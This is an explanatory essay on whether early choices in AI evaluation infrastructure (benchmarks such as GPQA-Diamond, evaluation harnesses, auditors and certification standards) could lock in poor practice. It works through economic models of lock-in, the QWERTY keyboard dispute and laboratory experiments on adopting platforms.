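# Path dependence in early choices of AI evaluation infrastructure and standards

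## What AI evaluation infrastructure is, and the claim that early choices will stick

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, and of products that contain them, to find out what they can do, how reliably they do it and what harm they might cause. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes it as a shared measuring layer that developers use to assess their own models, customers use to choose AI systems, funders use to allocate money and regulators use as grounds for intervening. Evaluation infrastructure is everything such a test depends on: the tasks, the software that runs them, access to the model, computing power, the format of the results, the evaluators and the rules they follow. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds the funding and agreements that keep the rest available over time.

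Nearly all of this infrastructure is only a few years old, yet much of AI evaluation already depends on a fairly small set of tests, programs, auditors and standards bodies. Some people worry that choices made quickly and for short-term reasons may become the normal way of judging AI, along with their flaws. They usually also hope that making the infrastructure open while it is young would prevent this.

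Six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. Later auditors will find it easiest to copy what the first ones examine and how they report it.

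### From a question to a public claim

Someone who wants to know how good a new model is at science will usually pick an existing benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, rather than write a test from scratch. A popular choice is GPQA-Diamond, which consists of 198 hard multiple-choice questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, tells outside evaluators to start by surveying the public benchmarks. It notes that two evaluation programs, Inspect and Moonshot, come with many benchmarks installed, and it asks evaluators to consider whether others have already reported results on the same benchmark. This advice is sensible, but it also makes each new evaluator slightly more likely to use what previous evaluators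 used.

A benchmark needs a harness, the software that sends the questions to the model, collects and scores the answers, and writes a log. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the benchmark the "what" of evaluation and the harness the "how". The paper analyzes 57 harnesses and finds a common workflow of five stages: set up the software and its credentials, load the model and the test data, run the test, score the answers, and report the results. The engineers who maintain a harness make dozens of small decisions that everyone who installs it inherits.

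*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows how small and how numerous these choices are. GPQA-Diamond was released with its own code, but practitioners no longer use it and instead rewrite the test inside larger harnesses. Epoch AI compared four of these rewrites and found different wordings of the instructions to the model and three different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1), the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI varied the wording and temperature on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. That gap could be chance, because on 198 questions a model that gets 77% right has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. On more complicated tests, the choice of software can change scores considerably more.

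The evaluator next needs access to the model, and has little control over how it gets that access. For a closed model, the developer decides who can use it and on what terms. This is usually through an API, which lets the evaluator send and receive text without seeing the model's workings. For a model with downloadable weights, the evaluator can rent access from one of many hosting companies. Epoch AI found that these hosts were the biggest source of variation in results. Some cut answers short. One never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so low, medium and high effort all produced the same performance.

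Scoring GPQA-Diamond is simple, since a short program can pick out the letter the model chose. When answers are free text, evaluators often have a second language model grade them, so the choice of grader also affects the score. The harness should record all of this. In its guidance, the Network asks evaluators to keep every input and output, the grader's own log, the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the code and the prompt templates. A result format is an agreed set of fields for this information. Without one, a reader comparing two laboratories' results has to work out by hand which settings each used.

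The score may then appear in the developer's release announcement or on a leaderboard, a published ranking of models. Epoch AI runs its own tests on Inspect and takes other results from outside leaderboards and original sources. It then fits a single index of AI capability to these results, and lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models behind that index. So a decision by a benchmark's writer or a harness engineer affects, two layers up, a single number that people quote as the state of the art.

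An auditor is an outside party that examines a developer's models or safeguards and reports on them. The developer usually picks the auditor and sets the terms. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large developers, and its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessment as something its members use "where appropriate".

A certification is an auditor's statement that a product or organisation has been checked against a named standard and meets it. Standards bodies such as ISO write the standards, and an accreditation body may check the auditor's competence and independence. AIUC-1, a private certification scheme, puts into practice several older frameworks, including the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, according to Schellman, an audit firm accredited under the scheme. A customer who asks for the certificate is therefore relying, probably without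 knowing it, on choices that several committees made years apart.

### Why an early choice might last

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Railway track is a familiar example. Puffert, in *Path dependence*, explains that the British engineer George Stephenson set the rails of his early railways 4 feet 8½ inches apart because he had worked with that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. More than half the world's railway routes now use that width, although engineers have mostly preferred a wider one.

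Railways have kept their old track width, even though the original rails and wagons wore out long ago, for two reasons. First, new wheels and track must fit the equipment already in use, which makes piecemeal change impractical. Second, a new line is worth more if trains from neighbouring lines can run on it. This is a network effect, in which an option becomes more useful to each user as more others use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the telephone as an example. It also discusses switching costs, which are what a user loses by moving to another option, such as the bother of closing one bank account and opening another. Lock-in occurs when users stay with an option because each would lose more than they gained by leaving alone, even if all would gain by moving together. For example, a railway that widened its track alone could no longer exchange trains with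 its neighbours.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A laboratory that reports its score on the benchmark its rivals use can compare its results with theirs without extra work. If it switches benchmarks, it must rewrite code and retrain staff, and it can no longer compare new results with old ones. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) identifies both a benefit and a danger in having a few widely adopted benchmarks. They give everyone common yardsticks, but they also steer research, because developers tend to optimise what gets measured.

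The railway analogy is imperfect, though. A laboratory can run an old benchmark and a new one in the same week, which is much cheaper than laying a second set of rails. Someone can also write a converter that lets users of one format read the output of another. How well the analogy holds despite these differences is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for a benchmark, a log format and a certificate.

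Path dependence is not necessarily harmful, since the option adopted first may be a good one. Economists have built formal models of when it leads to bad outcomes, and they disagree about how often it does. According to Puffert, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that people who can foresee a better outcome and coordinate on it will generally reach it, unless switching is not worthwhile. Puffert replies that people have the least foresight when a technology is new and unproven. Klemperer adds that early adopters' preferences tend to count for more than later adopters', and that this can be true even when switching is not especially hard.

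### Four kinds of openness

Almost everyone is in favour of "open" standards, which is easier when the word has several meanings. Mark Nottingham, who chairs the group that maintains the web's HTTP protocol, sorted some of them out in APNIC's *Openness in internet standards necessary but insufficient* (2024). The British government's definition concerns availability: users may copy, distribute and use the standard freely or at low cost. American and European rules concern the procedure, which must admit all interested parties. An ITU presentation, from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gets as far as ten separate wishes. For AI evaluation, four properties need to be kept apart:

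- open specification: anyone may read and implement the rules or format without fee or permission;
- open process: anyone may take part in writing and changing the rules;
- open records: results, logs or certificates are public, so that outsiders can check them;
- open entry: new evaluators, auditors or suppliers can join on published terms.

A system can be open in one of these ways and not the others. For example, a company could own a leaderboard whose software anyone can download and run, but change the rules when it likes, keep the logs private and decide by email which models to list. Only the specification would be open. The specification of ISO/IEC 42001 fails the test of "without fee", because IEC, one of its publishers, charges 225 Swiss francs for the text. But the standard does have a form of open entry, because a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms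 that audit and certify against it, as BSI, the British standards body, explains. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, describes ISO/IEC 42006 as a framework for accrediting such firms in Britain.

Formally open processes can also be less open than they look. Nottingham points out that standards work takes expertise, time and travel, so few people follow any one document, and a small group of specialists often acts as gatekeeper. He considers an open process necessary but not sufficient. Adan and colleagues found something similar in the joint tests that government AI institutes ran in 2025. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for one exercise, and its staff are co-authors of the report. According to the reports, the lead institute ran those tasks, using scoring instruments that the leads had built.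 The records don't document a way for Kenya's institute to run the test itself, or show whether it wanted one.

### What counts as poor practice

"Poor" needs a definition, or any practice that somebody dislikes will qualify. Four faults are serious enough to matter if they last.

One problem is a score that nobody else can reproduce. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, the US standards agency NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Of the 57 evaluation harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined, 96.5% could compute an average score but only 22.8% could attach a measure of uncertainty to it, so most users cannot tell from the harness alone whether a difference between two models is real. However, when Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its reruns, most matched closely, and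 it concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare.

A test can produce reproducible scores and still lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model that saw the questions during training may answer a reasoning test from memory. The Network also warns that automated grading pulls evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how, once such a test becomes a de facto standard, its flaws mislead the public and businesses about AI as well as specialists.

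Some evaluators also depend on those they judge. Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that can exercise judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or the supplier of computing power, can run and repeat the tests, and can keep working over time. Of the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, only two reached high independence, and those two controlled both the design and the resources. The researchers concede that the link between control and independence is partly automatic, because their definition includes the ability to run tests. Funding is another weakness. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the work.

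The last fault is that outsiders cannot check a result because the logs, the settings or the whole report stay private. This makes the other three faults hard to detect. Hiring an auditor does not automatically solve the problem. In the model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a ceremonial audit adds little to real detection, and an audit's value depends on independence, access, enforcement and the right to publish.

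### The claim in five premises

The full claim, that early choices could fix poor practice in place and that early openness would prevent it, needs all of the following to be true:

1. Early choices gain users because they already have users.
2. Some of the practices now spreading are poor.
3. Leaving them grows dearer with time.
4. Openness at an early stage would have led to better practice.
5. The costs of early openness, such as leaked test items or immature methods frozen too soon, are smaller than its benefits.

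The whole claim requires all five premises to hold. A person who gives each premise four chances in five, and treats them as independent, should put the whole claim at about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not independent, since strong network effects would support both the pull of existing users and the growing difficulty of leaving. But the diagnosis could be right and the remedy still fail. Poor practice might stick for a reason that openness doesn't address, such as who pays the auditor. Popularity is also weak evidence for the diagnosis, because a benchmark may have many users because it is good. Better evidence would be users who stay with an option after a superior one is available, or who switch only with great difficulty.

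Published test questions can end up in the next model's training data, which makes the test much less useful. The Network suggests keeping questions or answers private for this reason, and the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen in advance. Keeping records open can therefore conflict with keeping a test reliable, at least while the test is in use.

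The risk of freezing standards too early is harder to judge. The Network's guidance covers automated tests and leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools) to other documents. If everyone agreed today on a result format designed for question-and-answer tests, it might work badly for agents. Frequent revision is one way to avoid this, and Sensiba, another of AIUC-1's accredited auditors, reports that the standard is updated quarterly. The drawback is that a certificate from March and one from September may not mean the same thing.

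## Models of how early choices become hard to reverse

Economists have had mathematical models of lock-in since the 1980s, and the main ones are simple enough to work through by hand. The best known is by W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford University. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes two new technologies competing to replace an outdated one. In 1989, Arthur published the version that most people cite. Everyone in the model picks the best option available to them at the time, but the group can still end up with the worse technology.

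### Two technologies and a random queue

Call the technologies A and B. They could be two harnesses. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each must choose on arrival and keep that choice for good. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, half (type S) naturally prefer B, and the order of arrival is as random as a series of coin tosses. Each adopter also gains from everyone who has already chosen the same option. If nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

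| | Chooses A | Chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB |
| Type S | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB |

The natural preferences mean that aR is greater than bR and aS is less than bS. The numbers r and s are the gains from each earlier adopter.

At first everyone follows their natural preference, so A's lead, d = nA − nB, rises by one whenever an R arrives and falls by one whenever an S arrives. An S adopter chooses A instead once aS + s·nA exceeds bS + s·nB, which rearranges to d > (bS − aS)/s. Similarly, an R adopter chooses B once B's lead exceeds (aR − bR)/r. Past either point both types choose the leader, so the lead can only grow.

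Suppose the natural preference is worth 10 units to both types and each earlier adopter is worth 1 unit. When A leads by 10 adopters, an S adopter is indifferent, and we assume they stick with B. When A leads by 11, the S adopter picks A, and so does everyone who comes later.

Lock-in takes 121 adopters on average because d² starts at 0, grows by exactly 1 per adopter on average, and equals 11², or 121, at lock-in. The average growth is 1 because each adopter is equally likely to change d² to d² + 2d + 1 or to d² − 2d + 1. Individual runs vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 98 adopters.

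*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note, points out that each side's odds of winning follow from the "gambler's ruin" problem, in which two players bet on coin tosses until one is broke. In this example, A's chance of taking the whole market is (d + 11)/22, where d is A's lead in adopters. If the first adopter chooses A, that chance rises from 50% to about 55%, and a lead of 3 brings it to about 64%.

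In this model, a better option is more likely to win, but it can still lose. Suppose R adopters prefer A by 20 units, while S adopters still prefer B by only 10. A is now the better standard for the group as a whole. B needs a lead of 21 to win and A needs only 11, so A wins 21 times out of 32 and B wins the other 11, or about a third of the time.

In the model, switching away from the leading option also becomes more expensive over time. At a lead of 11, an S adopter gains only 1 unit by choosing A over B, so a subsidy slightly above 1 would bring that adopter back to B. At a lead of 500, the subsidy would have to exceed 490. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should tilt the process at the outset. He recognised that it might not know which option to favour, and that exploring many unproven technologies is also expensive. Keeping two options in balance is also difficult,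 because a small subsidy to the laggard has no effect and a large one drives out the leader.

How much of this applies to AI evaluation depends on whether the network benefit keeps growing. With no such benefit, each type of adopter chooses the option it prefers and the market splits roughly in half. If popularity makes an option worse, adopters move to the less popular one. Arthur also noted that two technologies can share the market if the benefits level off. In the example above, if a harness stops improving after its first 8 adopters, no lead can outweigh a preference of 10. The thousandth user of a harness probably adds less than the tenth, but the benefit may last longer for a leaderboard, because its purpose is comparison with everyone else.

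Having only two types of adopter is less of a problem. Arthur expected that with a wide spread of preferences, lock-in would happen gradually instead of at a sharp point of no return, but one side would have much the same tendency to win. *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking* (2008) modeled this variation with a bell curve of preferences and added direct network effects.

A bigger limitation is that nobody in the model ever switches. The model explains why newcomers join the leader, but it doesn't cover existing users who are considering leaving or laboratories that run both harnesses.

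### What a converter does to the sums

Arthur mentioned in passing that the return to one technology might also depend on how many people use the other. A converter that lets one harness read the other's logs creates this dependence, because the first harness's users get some of the benefit of the second's popularity.

Let c be the share of that benefit which the converter passes on. Write g for the natural preference gap and r for the gain per earlier adopter, the same for both types. The network benefit of choosing A is now r(nA + c·nB), and that of choosing B is r(nB + c·nA). Subtract one from the other and you get r(1 − c)(nA − nB). So newcomers abandon their natural preference only when

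lead > g / (r(1 − c)).

The lead at lock-in is the next whole number above this, and the average wait is still its square. For g = 10 and r = 1:

| Benefit passed on by the converter | Lead at lock-in | Average wait, in adopters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 121 |
| 50% | 21 | 441 |
| 90% | 101 | 10,201 |
| 99% | 1,001 | 1,002,001 |
| 100% | none | lock-in never happens |

With perfect compatibility the network benefit is the same whichever option you pick, so it drops out of the decision entirely.

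Even an imperfect converter can make lock-in unlikely, though, because the wait for lock-in grows roughly with 1/(1 − c)² and only a limited number of organisations evaluate AI. If there are 1,000 of them, a 90% converter reduces the chance of lock-in before the last one has chosen from almost certain to about 3 in 1,000.

A converter can reopen the market even if it arrives late. When A is 50 ahead, everyone chooses A. A 90% converter then shrinks A's network advantage from 50 units to 5, which is less than S adopters' preference of 10 for B, so they go back to choosing B. In this example, the converter can reopen the market at any lead up to 100.

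These calculations assume that the converter is free and works equally well in both directions. Whether real converters for AI results come close to 90% depends on what the original logs recorded, since no converter can recover a setting that nobody wrote down. Compatibility also only restores free choice, so if most evaluators prefer a sloppy method, they can keep using it even with a perfect converter.

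### The keyboard dispute

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when neighbouring type bars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the gunmaker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without type bars did not need Sholes's layout. One rival keyboard put DHIATENSOR in its home row, ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began offering QWERTY as an option.

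David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. First, the typist's training had to match the machine. Second, each extra QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, which gave the next typist a reason to learn QWERTY. Third, by the 1890s a manufacturer could change a keyboard cheaply, but a trained typist could not easily relearn one, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. In his view, the market had moved "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system" and stayed with it.

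David's argument depends on QWERTY being the inferior system. He relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which supposedly showed that typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they could find virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

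*Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in the magazine *Reason*, describes the hunt for the Navy study. Several libraries failed to find a copy before one turned up with a Dvorak enthusiasts' organisation in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse. In the study, 14 typists learned the Dvorak keyboard and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A comparison group of 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28%.

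This result is less decisive than it looks because the Navy measured the two groups differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but compared the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four, which hides much of the early improvement. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that using the average of the first four tests as the starting point was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Correcting this would still leave the Dvorak group ahead, but the study doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, so the remaining gap could come from the typists rather than the keyboards. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, according to a professor involved in later keyboard tests, ran the experiment.

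A later government test instead favored the standard keyboard. In a four-month trial by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, typists on the new keyboard were less accurate than those on standard machines, and their speed improved less. The blog post *Consider, from the post-WWII New York Times* (2014) quotes the newspaper's July 1956 report on the trial.

So David's ten-day figure is not credible. QWERTY's most famous critics never proved that it is inferior, though this doesn't prove that it is the best possible keyboard.

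More recent work also undermines the idea that QWERTY was an accident. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, looked at which letters sat next to each other inside the early machine, where the jams happened. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, neighbouring letters follow one another 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 with Dvorak's layout. QWERTY solved the jamming problem very well, but later typewriters didn't have that problem. This fits the pattern Arthur thought was most common in real life, in which people adopt a technology for sound reasons and everybody has adapted to it by the time conditions change.

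### Three degrees of path dependence

The more lasting contribution of the critics was to separate three claims that people tend to run together. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call them degrees of path dependence:

1. The first choice has lasting effects, but no harm results. Laboratories might settle on one of two equally good log formats.
2. The choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
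3. The choice is worse, and people could have avoided it with what they knew then, by some arrangement that was worth its cost.

They accept that the first two are everywhere. Only the third is a market failure, and they argue that it is rare.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on what adopters know. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is better once enough people use it. In Arthur's account, everyone chooses A. Liebowitz and Margolis object that if adopters can see the whole table of payoffs, and everyone benefits when more people adopt later, they can all foresee that B will be better and choose it. If only the later adopters benefit, everyone would rather wait, and the model must include some extra reason for anyone to go first.

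Ownership could give early adopters a reason to choose B, the better technology. An owner of B can pay them to join and recover the money from later adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 eventual adopters, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on these payments, compared with 1,450 for A's owner.

An early lead doesn't always last. Sony's Betamax video recorder had the US home market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its rival, VHS, went on sale in the United States in 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers switched to VHS because its larger cassette could record for longer. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

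This is a good reply to the view that an early lead is always decisive, but it applies less well to open specifications. If anyone may use a test format without paying, nobody can recoup the cost of persuading the first users to adopt it. A government, a charity or a large AI company could still pay, but it would need a motive other than later sales. Openness prevents an owner from locking users in by charging them to leave, but it also removes the profit motive for funding a switch to a better format. The critics limit their claim to markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) wrote that less is known about path dependence elsewhere, and much AI evaluation happens in standards bodies, universities and government institutes.

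The definition of third-degree path dependence is also very demanding. Liebowitz and Margolis don't count a worse outcome as a failure if coordinating everyone on the better one would have cost more than it was worth. This is reasonable for deciding whether to blame the market, but less helpful to a hospital relying on a misleading test score, which is just as misleading if nobody could have foreseen the problem.

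Arthur's logic survives the dispute, but the bar for applying it is much higher. A lasting flaw counts as harmful lock-in only if it persists because switching away from it is hard. For example, most harnesses still can't produce error bars. This omission was surely avoidable, since the statistical methods are very old. But a harness engineer could add the feature tomorrow without anyone's permission, so lock-in is a poor explanation.

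### Waiting for others, and moving too soon

Unlike Arthur's newcomers, existing users must decide whether to leave a standard they already use. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled this decision in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). In their model, users switch if they all want the new standard and all know this. But if each user knows only its own preferences, they may keep the old standard even when they would all prefer the new one.

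In a simplified version, two laboratories use the same old benchmark. Each privately knows how much it would gain if both moved to a new one, and this gain is equally likely to be any value from −10 to +10. A laboratory loses 4 if it is the only user of a benchmark, old or new. Each can either move now or wait to see what the other does.

Suppose laboratories move first when they would gain at least 2 units from the new benchmark, and each has a 40% chance of gaining that much. If a laboratory that would gain exactly 2 moves first, the other will follow unless the new benchmark would leave it more than 4 units worse off, which has a 30% chance. Moving first is therefore worth 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.8 on average. If the laboratory waits, it gets its 2 units only when the other moves first, so waiting is also worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The break-even point is therefore 2, and a laboratory that would gain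 less prefers to wait.

Now suppose both laboratories would gain 1. Each waits for the other to move first, so they stay on the old benchmark although both would be better off on the new one. Economists call this excess inertia. It can happen with only two users, no contracts and no retraining.

The same model also produces the opposite mistake, a switch that should not happen. One laboratory would gain 2.5 by switching, so it moves first. The other would lose 3 by following but 4 by staying behind alone, so it follows, leaving them worse off by half a unit in total. In a 1986 follow-up paper, Farrell and Saloner studied users who arrive over time. The first to adopt a new technology bear most of the burden of incompatibility, which can delay a good change. They also ignore the losses of the users they strand on the old technology, which can speed up a bad change.

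Farrell and Saloner found that if users can tell each other what they want, they no longer get stuck when everyone favours the move, but disagreement can become a bigger obstacle. A handful of AI laboratories whose staff all know one another should therefore be able to move when they all want to. Experiments are a better guide than the model to how often groups get stuck, because real people may not reason as carefully as the model assumes.

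Coordinating early is also risky because people may agree on something before anyone knows whether it's any good. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by Robin Cowan in which two technologies have unknown merits. Each use of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is. Users who pick what looks best today will neglect the other technology, so nobody finds out whether it would have been better. A planner who cared about later users would run more trials.

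Suppose there are two result formats, and each independently has an even chance of being good (worth 10 units a year to each user) or useless (worth 0). Picking one today gives each user an average of 5 units a year. If users try both for a year and then choose, there's a 75% chance that at least one is good, so they can expect 7.5 units a year afterwards. The trial gives each user an expected gain of 2.5 units for every year the standard lasts, but leaves them without a common format for one year.

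If the standard will last ten years, waiting to standardise looks sensible unless a common format is enormously valuable now. If users could easily switch after a year, there would be much less reason to wait, provided somebody kept testing the alternative. A good converter between formats therefore reduces the risk of standardising early as well as the risk of lock-in.

### Two models of AI evaluation

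Unlike these models, two from 2026 were built with AI in mind. Both deal more with how tests and audits change behaviour than with which test becomes dominant.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* is a computer simulation with six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. It runs for 40 monthly rounds. Each developer has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work. Each benchmark rewards its own mixture of the six, which the developers have to infer from their scores. The developers then decide how to divide their budgets. In some runs the decisions follow fixed rules, and in others a language model makes them in the role of a company's strategy team, a funder or a regulator.

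The simulated benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, so a developer that optimizes for scores builds something slightly different from what its customers need. The researchers measure this mismatch as the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most closely match what it tests.

They then had the evaluator keep the test questions and weighting private, an arrangement called a private holdout. This shrank the gap on most benchmarks and widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden part rewarded. Secrecy makes a test harder to game, but a secret test still misdirects developers if it rewards the wrong things.

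The researchers describe the simulation as a way of generating hypotheses, and it can't support much more than that. They set the mismatch between benchmarks and consumers by hand, so the simulation doesn't show that one exists. The reporting rule also inflates published scores, because a developer reports its best result so far and each result includes random error. Even if a model's ability never changed, its published score after 40 rounds would be about two standard errors too high. In the standard version, the benchmarks appear in a preset order, so the simulation doesn't test whether a bad one would keep its users when a better one came along.

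The other model, from *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, centres on switching costs. It has a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer, the organisation that buys and uses it. The vendor first chooses how easy the system is to audit and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring produces evidence, which can lead to a penalty for the vendor and some compensation for the deployer.

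Lock-in reduces the compensation a deployer can get with its evidence, because the deployer can't credibly threaten to leave. The model divides the value of recourse by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. A locked-in deployer gains less from monitoring, so it monitors less. The vendor is then less likely to be caught and spends less on preventing harm. It also makes the system exactly as auditable as the buyer's rules require, since extra openness only increases its risk of a penalty. The result, termed proxy compliance, is that the vendor passes every visible check while preventing less harm than would be best for society.

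In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. The equations give the following:

| Switching cost | Independent audit pressure | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 37% |
| 1 | none | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

Lowering the switching cost reduces the chance of harm, but solving the same equations with a switching cost of zero still leaves it at about 21%. Independent auditing has a much larger effect here. Under the paper's formula, an audit pressure of about 0.42 is enough to eliminate harm at any switching cost. The last row of the table uses more than twice that, so the lower switching cost in that row contributes nothing. In this example, at least, a locked-in customer with a strong independent auditor is safer than a customer who can switch freely but has no such auditor.

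The numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data. The model has one vendor and no passage of time, so there is no competitor to switch to and no reputation to lose. It concerns the cost of changing AI suppliers, not benchmarks or auditors. It takes that cost as given, so it can show how lock-in affects monitoring but not how lock-in arises. It also treats the independent audit as a number in an equation and does not include anyone who pays for it.

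## Experiments on adopting standards and paying auditors

Experimenters can count how often real people get stuck on a worse option. They can also identify the worse option more easily than historians of the typewriter can, because experimenters set the payoffs.

### Leaving an inferior platform

Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, tested the idea that people keep choosing an inferior option because they expect everyone else to. According to Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), the 80 participants played in groups of four. Each group had two players of each of two types, comparable to buyers and sellers. In each of 15 periods, every player chose one of two marketplaces, or platforms, and paid its fee. Only one platform, usually the worse one, was open for the first five periods.

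Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, reprinted the payoffs when they repeated the experiment. In one version of the game, a seller earns these amounts after fees, and the same table works for buyers with the roles reversed:

| Who else is on the seller's platform | Platform A (better) | Platform B (worse) |
|---|---|---|
| No buyers | 1 | 1 |
| One buyer and the other seller | 4 | 2 |
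| One buyer | 7 | 5 |
| Both buyers and the other seller | 9 | 7 |
| Both buyers | 10 | 8 |

In a game where four players each choose A or B, everyone earns 9 if all four choose A and 7 if all four choose B. Hossain and Morgan ran 60 markets of this general kind, and every one settled on a single platform, never the worse one. They concluded that the danger of QWERTY-type outcomes lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Lab...Rats!* (2012).

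Leaving B is fairly easy in this game, though. A seller who moves from B to A alone earns 1 instead of 7 for that period. But if a buyer and a seller, half the group, move together, they still earn 7 each, while the pair they leave behind drop to 5.

The five-period head start for B also leaves participants with no B equipment or skills, and a platform's value depends only on who is using it now. In Arthur's model, by contrast, every past adopter adds to the benefit. Bozzo (2009) similarly objected on the blog Angry Bear that the payoffs leave out what people gain from learning through use and from products developed around a technology. He thought Arthur-style payoffs would easily produce lock-in. The experiment is therefore good evidence that expectations alone rarely keep a small group on an inferior option, but much weaker evidence about expectations combined with years of investment.

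The good result was fragile even without any investment. Heggedal and Helland ran the game with 108 students in Norway, keeping the original payoffs for 48 of them and changing one number in each table for the other 60. In the table above, they raised the payoff for a seller who is alone on the worse platform with both buyers from 8 to 19. No group should stay in that position, because the other seller earns 1 and would get 7 by joining, so under standard theory the change should make no difference.

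It made a very large difference. Each student played three 15-period games. For the groups whose last game used the table above, these are the average shares of choices in that game that went to the better platform, once both platforms were open:

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse platform | 93% | 24% |
| Better platform | 99% | 51% |

A head start for the worse platform now did some harm, which Hossain and Morgan had not found. The remaining groups played their last game with a second payoff table, always with a head start for the worse platform. In those games, the better platform's share was about 98% with the original payoffs and 33% with one raised. Each figure averages only four or five groups, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a similar failure also occurred outside Norway. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and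 Morgan (2011) found that markets generally tipped to the more efficient platform. Yet Heggedal and Helland note that in that study's games with a raised payoff of this kind, the better platform's share hovered around 50% to 60%.

Heggedal and Helland's explanation is that people repeat choices that have paid well. A player who happens to be the only seller facing two buyers on the worse platform gets a windfall and returns to that platform, although the windfall disappears when the other seller follows. They compare the windfall to the high profits a firm can earn when it has one side of a market to itself. Similarly, the only company selling certificates for a weak AI evaluation standard might be reluctant to move to a better standard where it would have competitors.

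With the raised payoff, players failed to agree on a platform, which is different from being locked in to a bad one. In the last game, 27% of them changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland say that these are not QWERTY outcomes. The equivalent in AI would be laboratories reporting results that nobody can compare because they used different benchmarks, rather than all using the same bad benchmark.

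### Early popularity in a music market

Players in the platform games knew the payoffs, but someone choosing a benchmark usually has to guess which one is better and may treat other people's choices as a hint. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured how much such hints influence a group's choices. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and attracted 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

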